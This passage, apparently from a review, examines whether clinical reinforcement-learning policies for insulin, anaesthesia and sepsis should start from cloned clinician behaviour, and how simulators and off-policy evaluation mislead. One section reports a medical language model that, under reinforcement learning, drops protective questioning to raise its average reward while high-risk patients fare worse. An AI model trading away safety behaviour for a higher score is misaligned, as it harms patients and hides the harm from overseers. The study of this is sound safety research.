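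The best-known simulator in this field, UVA/Padova, models type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes almost no insulin and the patient must replace it. Its equations describe how a meal raises blood glucose and injected insulin lowers it. Its 300 virtual patients differ in traits such as insulin sensitivity and how fast the stomach empties. Frost and colleagues note that researchers may use it instead of animal studies before testing an insulin controller in people.

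A simulator also lets researchers treat the same patient twice under the same conditions, which no hospital could do. They could treat a virtual patient with a random policy, then rerun the simulation with a cloned policy and the same meals and sensor errors. Any difference in the hours of low glucose would come from the policy's starting point.

Published results often leave out what happened during learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) trained a separate policy for each of 30 simulated patients, either from scratch for 300 rounds or from a pretrained policy for 50. The researchers discarded runs in which glucose left the range of 30 to 1,000 mg/dL during validation (the usual target is 70 to 180), then kept the round with the lowest risk. This is a sensible way to choose a final policy, but the discarded runs would matter most to a patient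 being treated while the policy learned. Cutting training from 300 rounds to 50 probably reduces exposure to bad doses, but the round counts don't show how many remain.

A simulator also contains only the effects its makers put into it. If its equations omit how an infection raises the need for insulin, a policy can train on a million virtual patients without learning that effect.

Simulators built from hospital records have a different gap. The ICU-Sepsis simulator, for example, treats rare doses as if they had the average effect of common ones. Choudhary and colleagues calculate that the best possible policy in this simulator would keep 88% of patients alive, compared with 78% for the doctors. This suggests that choosing better among common doses might help, but the simulator would show no harm even if a policy gave dangerous doses throughout its training.

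A third kind of simulator uses a neural network to predict the patient's next state. RL-DITR, an insulin-dosing system that researchers later tested in patients, uses this kind. The network can make a prediction for any dose, but the prediction is unreliable when the training data contain little evidence about that dose in similar patients.

### Insulin and anaesthesia

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to choose the insulin dose at each meal. People with diabetes often calculate this dose with a standard formula, and the policy adjusts the formula's three parts:

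dose = g₁ × (carbohydrate / carbohydrate ratio) + g₂ × (glucose above target / sensitivity) − g₃ × insulin still active

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the sensitivity is how much one unit lowers glucose. The policy chooses the multipliers g₁, g₂ and g₃, each between 0.2 and 2. Setting all three to 1 gives the standard dose.

Zhu and colleagues first trained a network with random initial weights on the simulator's average virtual patient, adding random noise to its multipliers so that it would explore, until the critic's error settled. They then copied the resulting policy to each individual virtual patient and trained it further, briefly and with limits on the dose. Each individual's policy therefore started from simulated exploration, not from clinicians' decisions.

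After personalisation, adults spent 80.9% of the time in the target range, compared with 74.1% using the standard formula. For adolescents, the share rose from 54.9% to 61.6%, and low glucose became less common. These figures come from separate tests on ten adults and ten adolescents after training, so they don't measure how much low glucose the policy caused while adapting.

The limits during personalisation were also loose. The multipliers had to be above 1 if glucose was too high and below 1 if it was too low. Suppose a patient with a glucose of 150 mg/dL and a target of 110 eats 60 grams of carbohydrate. If one unit of insulin covers 10 grams or lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, and one unit from an earlier dose is still active, the standard dose is 6 + 1 − 1 = 6 units. Because 150 is within the normal range, neither limit applies, and the policy could choose a dose as large as 12 + 2 − 0.2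 = 13.8 units. The extra 7.8 units would be enough to lower glucose by another 312 mg/dL, more than twice the patient's starting level. Zhu and colleagues call their limits simple and suggest stricter ones for clinical use.

A supervised start would have been easy to add here. Training the network to output multipliers of 1 would have made it start from the standard formula, and it would then have explored small changes to a dose that patients already use.

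*Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to directly testing a safer start. It compared random starting values for a policy with values calculated from each simulated patient's own data, which made the first adjustments smaller for patients whose glucose responded more strongly to insulin. During the first two weeks, patients with the calculated values spent less time with low glucose than those with random values, in both type 1 and type 2 diabetes, but slightly less time in the target range and slightly more above it. That is usually a good tradeoff, since low glucose can kill within hours and high glucose mostly does its damage over years. However, the starting values did not come from imitating clinicians, so the result supports careful starts in general more than it supports cloning.

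A brief search of research on glucose control and anaesthesia, but not ventilation, found no study that compared starting from a random policy with starting from one cloned from clinicians and counted unsafe events during learning. Two studies of propofol, a drug that keeps patients unconscious during surgery, each include part of such a comparison. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained and tested a policy entirely on simulated patients, whose response to the drug they varied at random. *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* (2023) trained a policy on anaesthetists' records and penalised doses far from those the anaesthetists gave, but evaluated the policy on records and did not refine it online.

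Starting from a clinician's choice doesn't guarantee that the search for a better one will be safe. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) considers a program that starts from a diabetologist's settings for a patient's insulin formula and looks for better ones. If engineers tune the algorithm badly, it can end with settings significantly worse than the diabetologist's. Even a well-tuned algorithm may try settings during the search that cause low glucose more often.

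Some systems therefore add a separate safety check, but the check may also need time to learn. In *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a patient's glucose and used it to simulate the next 30 minutes under 30 possible sequences of insulin doses. The system rejects any sequence predicted to take glucose below 54 mg/dL and gives the first dose of the best remaining one. If it rejects them all, a fallback rule scales the dose according to the current glucose and how fast it is changing. Simulated adults spent 72.5% of the time in the target range, slightly more than with the baseline, and severe highs and lows were no more common.

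The predictor learns from the policy's own early doses, and the system switches the check on only when the predictor's typical error falls below 15 mg/dL. The patient therefore has no such protection early in learning, when a policy with random weights is most dangerous. Training the predictor on past records would shorten this unprotected period. The safety margin is thin even once the check is on. If the prediction is 60 mg/dL and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, the true value has about a one in three chance of being below 54 mg/dL.

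Huang and colleagues describe two other ways to avoid a random start. One earlier system began with a conventional insulin controller in charge and gradually gave more weight to the learned policy, with results comparable to the conventional controller's. The other approach is offline reinforcement learning, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) applied to data from a conventional controller. According to Huang and colleagues, this raised the time in range from 61.6% to 65.3% with less than a tenth of the data that online learning needs to become stable. Like cloning, both approaches start from a working controller, but here the good behaviour comes from a machine whose decisions, unlike doctors', are consistent and fully recorded.

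### When the records distort the timing of decisions

The simulated trial by Frost and colleagues shows how badly a clone can do when its training data misrepresent the timing of decisions. They had found reversals of cause and effect in real records. To find out whether these reversals harm patients, they tested policies trained on such data, using 30 patients from the UVA/Padova simulator.

Frost and colleagues first trained a policy by trial and error in the simulator to stand in for a competent clinician. They chose a version from partway through training, with 70% to 80% of the best performance, to leave room for improvement. This simulated clinician made decisions at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours, and its treatment of 18 virtual patients produced 10 million recorded steps. They then prepared several versions of the data. One kept the original timing, one recorded a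 separate decision every 10 minutes, and others averaged the data over blocks of two or four hours. They trained a clone and two kinds of offline reinforcement learning policy on each version, repeated each training run 50 times, and tested the resulting policies on six new virtual patients.

All the policies trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. The clones had the most dangerous failures. A simulated stay lasted 48 hours unless glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600, and nearly every stay ended early when a clone trained on blocked data chose the insulin doses. The clones did not explore in these tests, since each gave the average of its predicted doses. Online refinement that started from such a clone would therefore begin with a dangerous policy.

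Recording a decision every 10 minutes avoided the averaging but caused another problem. If the clinician set an infusion and left it for two hours, the data contained 12 decisions instead of one. A policy that is wrong on 1% of decisions would make at least one error in 11% of such periods, and the errors can compound. Frost and colleagues suggest that this is why policies trained on these data did worse than expected even when they could act every 10 minutes.

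Off-policy evaluation failed to detect the damage from blocked data. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the offline reinforcement learning policies achieved, because it used the same distorted records the policies were trained on. When the data kept their original timing, its estimates were fairly accurate. A hospital that checked a policy only against its blocked records could therefore approve it for a trial because of an error in the data.

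The experiment probably exaggerates the effect for some treatments. The intervals between decisions were random, whereas a real clinician returns sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Glucose can also change a lot within four hours, so blocks of that length hide more changes in diabetes than they would in a slower condition. Frost and colleagues didn't test online refinement, so it is unknown whether a policy could recover from such a start, or how many patients it would harm first.

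### When safety scores miss the danger

Qin and colleagues built a system with most of the protections described earlier, including a mask, safety rules and expert queries. They tested it on a *digital twin*, a network that predicts how a patient will respond to treatment, and on a stream of synthetic patients. The training data came from 10,000 synthetic patients treated according to a cautious rule the researchers wrote.

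In the online test, the system queried a simulated expert at 13% of steps, while four other learning methods did so at 14% to 21%. After 1,000 steps, the researchers made new patients about 22 years older to test how the change affected the methods. All five passed every safety check.

Every method scored perfectly, so the test cannot show which is safer. The score is the share of recommended actions that pass the rules, so an action that harms a patient without breaking a rule counts as safe. In the online test, all the methods also saw the same sequence of patient states, so a bad recommendation could not make a patient worse. The digital twin scales each measurement from 0 to 1 and lets it change by at most 0.05 per step, so even a lethal treatment could not make blood pressure collapse suddenly. The experiment provides good evidence that the software runs quickly and needs an expert fairly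 rarely, but little evidence about the danger of learning online. It also did not include a random start for comparison.

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measure safety separately from the benefit of treatment. Their simulator combines simple equations for the body with a network fitted to patient data. For sepsis, they built 770 models of individual patients and tested policies on 70 patients they had left out when training shared policies. They measured benefit with the SOFA score, which rises as organs fail, and safety as the share of time that blood lactate stayed below 4 mmol/L. Lactate often rises when tissues get too little oxygen.

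The two measures did not always improve together. Among policies trained on groups of similar patients, those that could choose when to make the next decision had a slightly better average SOFA score than those that decided at fixed times (7.16 versus 7.23), but their patients had safe lactate for less of the time (88.4% versus 91.5%). Flexible timing had the same mixed effect on policies trained for individual patients, but it improved both measures for a single policy trained on all patients. Each policy had only one training run and the patients varied widely, so differences of this size may be due to chance, but they are still a reason not to judge refinement by one average score.

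A safety measure can also count harm in only one direction. In MedGym's second simulator, for patients with dangerously low blood pressure, the target range is 65 to 80 mmHg, but the safety score counts any pressure of at least 65 as safe, so a policy that gave far too much vasopressor could get a perfect score. Under one policy, the average pressure was 81, above the target range.

MedGym's main experiments used offline data from a policy that had already learned in the simulator, and did not test starting from a policy cloned from clinicians. The original policy kept lactate in the safe range 100% of the time for ten test patients. When trained on those data for each patient, a standard offline method did so 84% of the time, and a more cautious method that penalises actions unsupported by the data did so 99.9% of the time. Neither matched the original policy's SOFA score at the end of treatment.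 Staying close to good past treatment preserved its safety here, but the original policy was far more consistent than a hospital's doctors would be.

### A careful start that refinement undid

Besides drug doses, clinical decisions include what to ask a patient, when there is enough information to make a recommendation, and what to recommend. A language model that helps with medical questions has to make these decisions. Developers commonly start these models with supervised training too, using example conversations, and then use reinforcement learning, which can change the behavior learned from the examples.

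Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied what happens to careful questioning during that second stage. In one of their tasks, a patient requests a refill of a blood pressure drug or a painkiller. The model can ask about 12 findings, such as worsening kidney function or dehydration, and a simulator answers yes or no. The model then chooses one of five actions, which include approving, changing or denying the refill. Each case has a hidden level of risk, and the reward is:

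reward = value of the chosen action for that level of risk − 0.03 × number of questions

Because Murphy and Saenz wrote all the rules, they could calculate the best sequence of questions for every case. They trained MedGemma, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, on 800 example conversations that followed either this sequence or a checklist. They then refined it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt each case eight times and makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. They tested each version on 60 new cases, seven of them high-risk.

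| Version of the model | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After supervised training | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

Supervised training made the model ask more questions and do better with high-risk patients, but its overall reward fell, largely because it asked low-risk patients too many questions. Reinforcement learning then raised the overall reward well above its original level, but the model asked less than half as many questions, and its score with high-risk patients fell below the original model's.

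The way GRPO compares attempts helps explain this. Suppose all eight attempts at a case end in the same action, which has a reward of 0.90. An attempt with three questions gets 0.81 and one with a single question gets 0.87, so the update favours the shorter attempt. High-risk patients look like other patients until the model asks the right question, and most patients are not high-risk, so skipping that question usually leads to a higher reward.

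If the overall figure is a simple average, the seven high-risk patients lost about 0.16 each from reinforcement learning, while the 53 others gained about 0.15 each. That is an improvement unless a point lost by a high-risk patient matters more than about seven points gained by others. It easily could in medicine, if the loss is kidney failure and the gain is a shorter conversation. The reward may already account for some of this difference, since the value of each action depends on the patient's risk, but Murphy and Saenz chose those values themselves and clinical experts have not validated them.

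Another common measure did not show the decline at all. Murphy and Saenz had the model attempt each test case 12 times and counted a success if at least one attempt came close to the ideal reward. By this measure, the model succeeded on every high-risk case both before and after reinforcement learning. But a patient gets only one attempt, and a model that gets a case right only a quarter of the time still has a 97% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts.

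Here the overall score rose while the behaviour that protected high-risk patients disappeared, so a hospital that tracked only average results would think that refinement had worked. Researchers could see the drops in the robot tasks because the overall score fell.

The evidence for the refill result is thin because it comes from one training run, seven high-risk cases and a small model. A larger model might keep its careful habits. The simulated patients also always answer correctly, and the supervised training used ideal conversations and checklists instead of clinicians' records. A related experiment gives the result some support. Murphy and Saenz ran GRPO three times, without supervised training first, on a task about diagnosing chest or abdominal pain. The average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285, while the number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8 and the high-risk reward fell from 0.160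 to 0.098. The test had only two high-risk cases, so the fall in questions is more convincing than the fall in high-risk reward.

### Rewarding the model for asking

One remedy is to reward useful questions during training. Murphy and Saenz measured how much each answer reduced uncertainty about the patient's hidden condition and added this to the reward:

training reward = ordinary reward + λ × total reduction in uncertainty

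They tested all models with the ordinary reward, so a model could not raise its test score just by collecting this bonus. In the chest and abdominal pain task, the bonus raised the average reward from 0.285 to 0.313 and the high-risk reward from 0.098 to 0.157. The high-risk reward was then about the same as before training. The model still asked only 2.1 questions per case, while the ideal was about 3.9.

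In the refill task, the bonus only delayed the damage. Early in reinforcement learning, the high-risk reward was 0.205 with the bonus, slightly above its level after supervised training, and −0.007 without it. By the end, the reward with the bonus had fallen to 0.043, barely higher than without it. Stopping early would have kept most of the benefit of the supervised start, but to know when to stop, developers would have to test the model repeatedly on many more than seven high-risk cases.

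The size of the bonus also matters. In a third task, choosing the dose of a blood-thinning drug, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 units and carried a penalty of 0.03, so λ had to be about 0.1 for the bonus to offset the penalty. The model asked 1.2 questions per case with λ at 0.03 and 4.1 with λ at 0.2, compared with an ideal of about 2.8. With λ at 0.1 it asked 2.7, but its average reward was slightly lower than with no bonus. Better questioning could add little reward in that task because the best fixed action was already nearly as good as ideal questioning.

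Murphy and Saenz also tried separating the two skills into phases. In the first phase the model could only ask questions, and in the second it chose an action using only the answers it had collected. In the chest and abdominal pain task, this version's high-risk reward reached 0.248 partway through training but fell to 0.158 by the end, while the number of questions rose to 5.0. The model had become over-cautious with low-risk patients, asking them questions that could not change their treatment.

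### Gaps inherited from the supervised data

Supervised pretraining can also leave gaps if its examples include too few rare cases. To test whether reinforcement learning would fill such a gap, Murphy and Saenz returned to the chest and abdominal pain task and removed high-risk examples from the supervised data.

When they removed all of them, the model didn't choose emergency treatment in any sampled conversation. Reinforcement learning can't make an action more probable if the model never tries it. In that situation, Murphy and Saenz recommend more supervised training or better data before reinforcement learning.

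When they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its conversations. Its overall average reward was 0.337, the highest of any model in this task at the end of training, but its average on the 14 high-risk cases among the 200 test cases was −0.285. The model usually failed to handle these high-risk patients well, although it was able to, since at least one of its 12 attempts at each case came close to ideal.

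Both of Murphy and Saenz's modified methods reduced the number of high-risk cases in which any of 12 attempts came close to ideal. Reinforcement learning seems like it should solve this problem, because the right behaviour was already there and only needed to become more common. With the bonus for useful questions, the number of near-ideal cases fell from 14 to two. The high-risk reward rose to 0.092, so the model avoided the worst mistakes more often, but it asked these patients only 1.4 questions on average and its overall reward fell to 0.236. With separate phases for asking and deciding, the number of near-ideal cases fell to five and the high-risk reward rose to 0.040. That model asked 4.3 questions per case and did much worse with low-risk patients.

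Both methods therefore made the average high-risk outcome less bad without teaching the model the right procedure. Murphy and Saenz suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened easier strategies, such as asking less or asking about everything, instead of the rare correct one. This is more likely because high-risk cases were rare. If they made up 7% of the 300 training cases, as in the test set, the model had only about 21 from which to learn the correct procedure, while training on all the others favoured different behaviour. This experiment also had only one training run per method and did not include ordinary GRPO.

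The same problem could arise with drug doses. If hospital records contain few patients with a rare complication, a clone will seldom give the right treatment for it, and refinement on ordinary patients may make that treatment rarer still. Adding more examples of the complication to the supervised data is probably easier and safer than relying on trial and error with patients. Developers can run the pretrained policy many times on simulated rare cases before refinement. If the right treatment never appears, reinforcement learning is unlikely to find it. If it appears sometimes, as it did here, refinement may still not make it reliable.

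Other research on clinical language models has tried different kinds of feedback, but it leaves open whether careful behaviour learned in supervised training survives reinforcement learning. Murphy and Saenz describe DoctorAgent-RL, a 2026 system in which a model playing a doctor questions another model playing a patient. The doctor model is rewarded for collecting information, following a protocol and diagnosing accurately. This should give it less incentive to skip questions, though the patient model can make mistakes that a rule-based simulator would not. A 2025 study by Savage and colleagues compared supervised training with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Preferences can cover qualities that are hard to score by rule, such as good communication, but Murphy and Saenz warn that a model can learn to exploit this kind of feedback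 too. They plan to repeat their main comparisons with a 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma and have a clinician review the resulting conversations without knowing how each model was trained.

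## Studies of historical patient records

Hospital records contain the outcomes of real patients rather than outcomes calculated from a programmer's equations, but none of those patients were dosed by the new policy. Researchers usually train a policy on most of the past admissions, then use off-policy evaluation to estimate how the remaining patients would have done under it. This method can test a cloned policy, or a clone that offline reinforcement learning has since changed. Online refinement can't be tested this way because it needs the results of the policy's own actions, so these studies provide evidence about how good a starting point is, but very little about what happens once the policy begins to learn on a ward.

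### Scoring a policy that has treated nobody

A common method, importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight:

w = product, over the patient's decisions, of π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

Here π is the new policy and π_b is the estimated behaviour policy. If the new policy always gives a dose that doctors gave half the time, a patient who received it counts double after one decision and 32 times after five. A patient who received any other dose counts for nothing. The weighted version of the method then averages the patients' total rewards R:

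estimated value = Σ wR / Σ w

A few patients can dominate this average, so careful studies also report the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If one patient in a sample of 100 has a weight of 50 and the others have 0.1 each, the effective sample size is 1.4.

Matsson and colleagues scored several sepsis policies this way, with +100 for survival and −100 for death. The doctors averaged 71.6, which corresponds to 86% survival. A policy that picked doses at random got the highest score, 97.9, which corresponds to 99% survival, but its effective sample size was 1.6 out of 2,297 patients.

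The weights explain this result. A random policy gives each of the 25 doses a probability of 0.04, so each time a patient received a dose that doctors give 1% of the time, the patient's weight is multiplied by 4. Six such doses in a row give a weight of 4⁶, or 4,096, while a patient on the usual doses has a weight near zero. One or two patients with unusual treatment therefore determine the score, and since most patients in the data survived, they usually did too. Any other policy that few doctors followed can also get a misleadingly high score.

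Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a new policy's value without importance weights. It fits a critic to the policy, much as engineers do for a frozen clone, and uses the critic's value for patients at the start of treatment as the estimate. It can learn from patients whose treatment matched the policy for only part of their stay, but the estimate is unreliable where the policy gives doses that doctors rarely gave. Researchers also test the policy in a patient simulator built from the records, which has the same weaknesses as any other simulator.

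The choice of evaluation method can decide which policy looks best. In *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data. The algorithms' results varied greatly with the evaluation method, the reward and the problem definition, and random policies sometimes beat trained ones. Luo and colleagues also criticised the field for leaving out simple comparisons, including supervised learning, without which a study can't show whether reinforcement learning improved on a policy cloned from clinicians.

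### Training on labels and outcomes together

Wang, He and colleagues (2018) did make the comparison in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation*. They argued that a program trained only to imitate doctors will copy their mistakes, and that one trained only to improve survival may prescribe treatments no doctor would accept. They therefore trained their system, SRL-RNN, on the weighted sum of expected reward and imitation loss described earlier.

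The data came from 22,865 intensive-care admissions. For each day of a stay, the program could choose any combination of 1,000 drugs, with a reward of +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not. A recurrent network summarised the earlier days. One of the comparison methods was closer to a supervised start. It trained a "guardian" on the doctors' prescriptions, then mixed the guardian's output with that of a reinforcement learning policy.

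| Method | Estimated mortality | Overlap with doctors' prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.1% | 0.376 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 21.2% | 0.064 |
| Pretrained guardian plus reinforcement learning | 20.2% | 0.363 |
| SRL-RNN | 15.7% | 0.409 |

Overlap is the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list had ten drugs, an overlap of 0.409 would mean about six in common, and 0.064 would mean about one. The labels kept the policy near ordinary practice, and results were best when labels and outcomes had roughly equal weight.

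The mortality figures are much weaker evidence. The researchers sorted the critic's values for test patients into narrow bands and calculated the share of patients in each band who died. They then averaged the critic's values for a policy and looked up the death rate for the band containing that average. Suppose 22% of patients died in the band around 5 and 16% in the band around 8. A policy with an average value of 8 would get an estimated mortality of 16%, even if the critic had overestimated the value of the policy's drug choices by 3 points. Offline training often produces such overestimates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that estimated mortality is not the same as mortality in a real clinic.

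The researchers' summary reports a reduction in estimated mortality of up to 4.4%, which matches the percentage-point gap between SRL-RNN and the best rival algorithm, not between SRL-RNN and doctors. In one check, a simpler method that combined labels with outcomes gave an odd result: adding patients' diagnoses and personal details to their vital signs and laboratory results raised estimated mortality from 18.4% to 21.3%. The researchers suggest that this method had trouble learning a robust policy, but the mortality estimate may also not track treatment quality very well.

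"Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation" also reports that only 1.6% of patients died where the doctors' prescriptions differed least from those of its model, SRL-RNN. But the difference was measured as the number of drugs on which the two prescriptions disagreed. That number has less room to grow for a patient on three drugs than for a patient on thirty, and the patient on three is probably less ill, so the low death rate may partly reflect milder illness.

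Yu and colleagues applied the same objective to 8,860 admissions. Every ten minutes, their program decided whether to take the patient off the ventilator and which of four levels of propofol to give. With the doctors' labels, it reached 99% agreement with the doctors on ventilation after 20 rounds of training, compared with 60 without the labels. The final agreement was almost the same, at 99.55% with labels and 99.48% without. For propofol, both versions agreed with the doctors 41.5% of the time, but the labels made the errors smaller (a mean squared error of 2.49, compared with 3.10 without them).

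Agreement of 99.55% is easy to reach because doctors rarely change whether a patient is on the ventilator. A patient with 48 hours of data has 288 ten-minute decisions. If doctors remove the ventilator once, a rule that always leaves things as they are agrees with them 287 times, or 99.65%. The program could easily have learned something close to this rule, because its input included whether the patient was currently on the ventilator.

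The paper concludes that the method "improves the therapeutic effect", but its results cover training speed and agreement with doctors, not patient outcomes. The researchers also left out patients who were not discharged from intensive care at the end of the admission, which would exclude anyone who died there. A program trained on the remaining records can't learn which decisions came before those deaths.

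### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician, the 2018 system that defined the sepsis problem, limited its policy to doses that doctors had given fairly often to patients in the same state, but did not train the policy to imitate doctors. Its developers estimated that the policy would do better than the doctors had, and reported that mortality was lowest among patients who had received the doses it recommended.

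Jeter and colleagues (2019) challenged these findings in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* Their most damaging result was that a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors under importance sampling in most runs. They also objected to the four-hour blocks, which are too coarse for a patient whose blood pressure is falling, and described a patient for whom their own version of the program gave worrying advice.

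Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug policy is scored only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that their own policy could not be benefiting in this way because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This shows that the AI Clinician is not effectively a no-drug policy, but the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations may still have been atypical. The exchange also established that the evaluation method can rank an obviously dangerous policy above real care.

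On safety, the reply stresses that the program "does not suggest rare decisions". In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients in the training data had received the recommended dose. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, 5% or fewer had received it. Even when the recommended dose was more common, there is little data for evaluating the program. If doctors had given the recommended dose 30% of the time at every decision, only about one patient in 20 million would have received it at all 14 decisions of a typical stay.

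The researchers also tested their model of how patients move between states by running 2.5 million simulated patients through it under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This very close match only confirms that the model reproduces the results of the treatment it learned from. The model could still be wrong about every dose that doctors seldom gave.

Some of the reply is persuasive. Jeter and colleagues had tried to reproduce the work with a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both fluids and vasopressors, which removed one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. Komorowski and colleagues also defended survival at 90 days as the reward, citing trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival. They wrote that doctors often give too much fluid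 because it makes the numbers look good for a few hours. They agreed with their critics that the system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients directly and needed prospective testing first.

### How close to the doctors should a policy stay?

Given these problems, Matsson and colleagues conclude that a policy should stay close enough to what doctors did that it can be tested on old records. Their method starts with a decision tree that groups patients whom doctors treat alike. The simplest policy always gives the most common treatment in the patient's group. A looser version uses the mask described earlier, which allows the k most common treatments. Another picks whichever of those k had the best average outcome. The table gives their sepsis results, with the scores converted to survival.

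| Policy | Estimated survival | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 2,297 |
| Most common dose | 87% | 64 |
| Three most common doses, in doctors' proportions | 88% | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 93% | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning | 95% | 1.7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 84% | 6.5 |

The estimated benefit of following the majority is small, but it has far more patients behind it than any result for reinforcement learning. The evidence is better still for rheumatoid arthritis, where doctors choose among eight types of treatment at visits months apart. There, giving the most common treatment lowered the estimated disease-activity score by about 1.8 points per visit, with an effective sample size of 406 out of 779. (A score of 10 separates low from moderate disease activity.)

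A policy that follows doctors' most common choice might beat the average doctor because, if doctors make different mistakes, the most common choice avoids many of them. But if most doctors make the same mistake, the policy will make it every time. The table also shows that the approach has little room to learn from outcomes, since using them to choose among just three ordinary doses cut the effective sample size from 629 to 7.

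Yan, Shen and colleagues take the opposite view in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. They argue that restricting each action separately makes a policy copy doctors' short-term habits and miss better plans for the whole stay. It also doesn't control what condition the patient ends up in. For example, a litre of fluid may be an ordinary dose, but a litre in every block for two days could put a patient in a condition rarely seen in the records.

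OGSRL estimates how densely the records cover each combination of patient state and dose, and limits how often the policy is expected to reach the sparsest combinations. Inside the well-covered region, the policy can combine doses in sequences that no doctor used. In plots of the states each policy reached, policies from methods that restricted only actions often left the region that the records cover, and adding the OGSRL limit kept them inside it. This fits the theory of compounding errors and is a good reason to monitor the states that patients reach under a cloned policy, as well as the doses it chooses.

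The paper's main result is a 78% reduction in estimated mortality, from 6.32% under standard care to 1.38%. This reduction was estimated in simulation, not observed in patients. The researchers built a model that predicts a patient's next state from the most similar past cases, trained the policy by letting it interact with that kind of model, and then counted how many simulated patients reached a "dead" state under the policy. A policy trained this way can learn to exploit the model's errors. If it does, testing it in the same kind of model will underestimate mortality.

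The other results fit this explanation. Among the policies with usable estimates, the two trained inside the patient model had the lowest estimated mortality, 1.38% and 2.32%. Four policies that learned directly from the records had estimates between 4.8% and 5.5%. Adding the limit on states to those methods slightly raised their estimated mortality, for instance from 4.86% to 5.53% for conservative Q-learning. The simulations also lasted only about three days, so a policy that delayed a death until the fourth day would appear to have prevented it.

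Yan and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, a policy that satisfies their constraint will probably stay within the region the records cover. The number of state-dose pairs required is:

N > √( log(1/δ) / (2g) )

Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, and g is the gap between the two thresholds that define the region. With δ = 0.05 and g = 0.01, 13 pairs would be enough, which is implausibly few for 13 patient variables and two drugs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, would require about 15,000 pairs even if the researchers had fixed the region in advance. Even if it held, the guarantee would only cover staying near the data, not patient survival.

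OGSRL still relies partly on short-term targets too. Its reward depends on the patient's organ-function score in each four-hour block, and its safety limits concern oxygen and urine output. The AI Clinician paper expressed distrust of targets of this kind because treatments that improved them had sometimes led to more deaths.

The case for keeping a supervised start close to doctors' choices is currently stronger, because a hospital can roughly check a policy built from common choices against hundreds of past patients. It has no comparable check on OGSRL's policy. But a policy that is easy to evaluate isn't necessarily good, and the records can mislead even when many patients match.

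### When the reason for a treatment is missing

Doctors act on things they see at the bedside and never write down. In an invented example, 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but 300 of them are visibly very ill. Early vasopressors raise survival from 50% to 60% among the very ill and from 90% to 92% among the rest. The doctors give the drugs mostly to the very ill.

| Patients | Early vasopressors: survivors | No early vasopressors: survivors |
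|---|---|---|
| Look very ill | 144 of 240 (60%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Do not look very ill | 92 of 100 (92%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| All, as the records show them | 236 of 340 (69%) | 570 of 660 (86%) |

A program that learns from outcomes has only the bottom row as data, so it treats early vasopressors as deadly and stops giving them. It predicts that 864 of every 1,000 patients would survive, but only 780 would, compared with 806 under the doctors. This error is due to *confounding*. The severity of the illness affects both the treatment and the outcome, so the program attributes deaths caused by the illness to the treatment.

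A clone does less damage, with about 795 survivors. It gives early vasopressors to 34% of patients, as the doctors did, but without regard to who looks very ill. It loses part of the doctors' skill but doesn't rely on a wrong conclusion about the drug. However, a policy of always giving the most common treatment never gives early vasopressors, so it also ends with 780 survivors. Importance sampling would overestimate this number at 864, despite a large effective sample size of 660, because a large sample reduces chance error but not confounding.

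Online refinement could correct the error. When a program draws doses from the clone's probabilities, it ignores how patients look, so the treated and untreated groups contain the same share of very ill patients. Survival would then be 82.4% with early vasopressors and 78.0% without. A reliable comparison would need about 1,300 patients in each group, and around 57 of those who went without the drug would die because they did not receive it. If doctors could overrule the program whenever a patient looked very ill, the bias would return unless the analysis accounted for their decisions.

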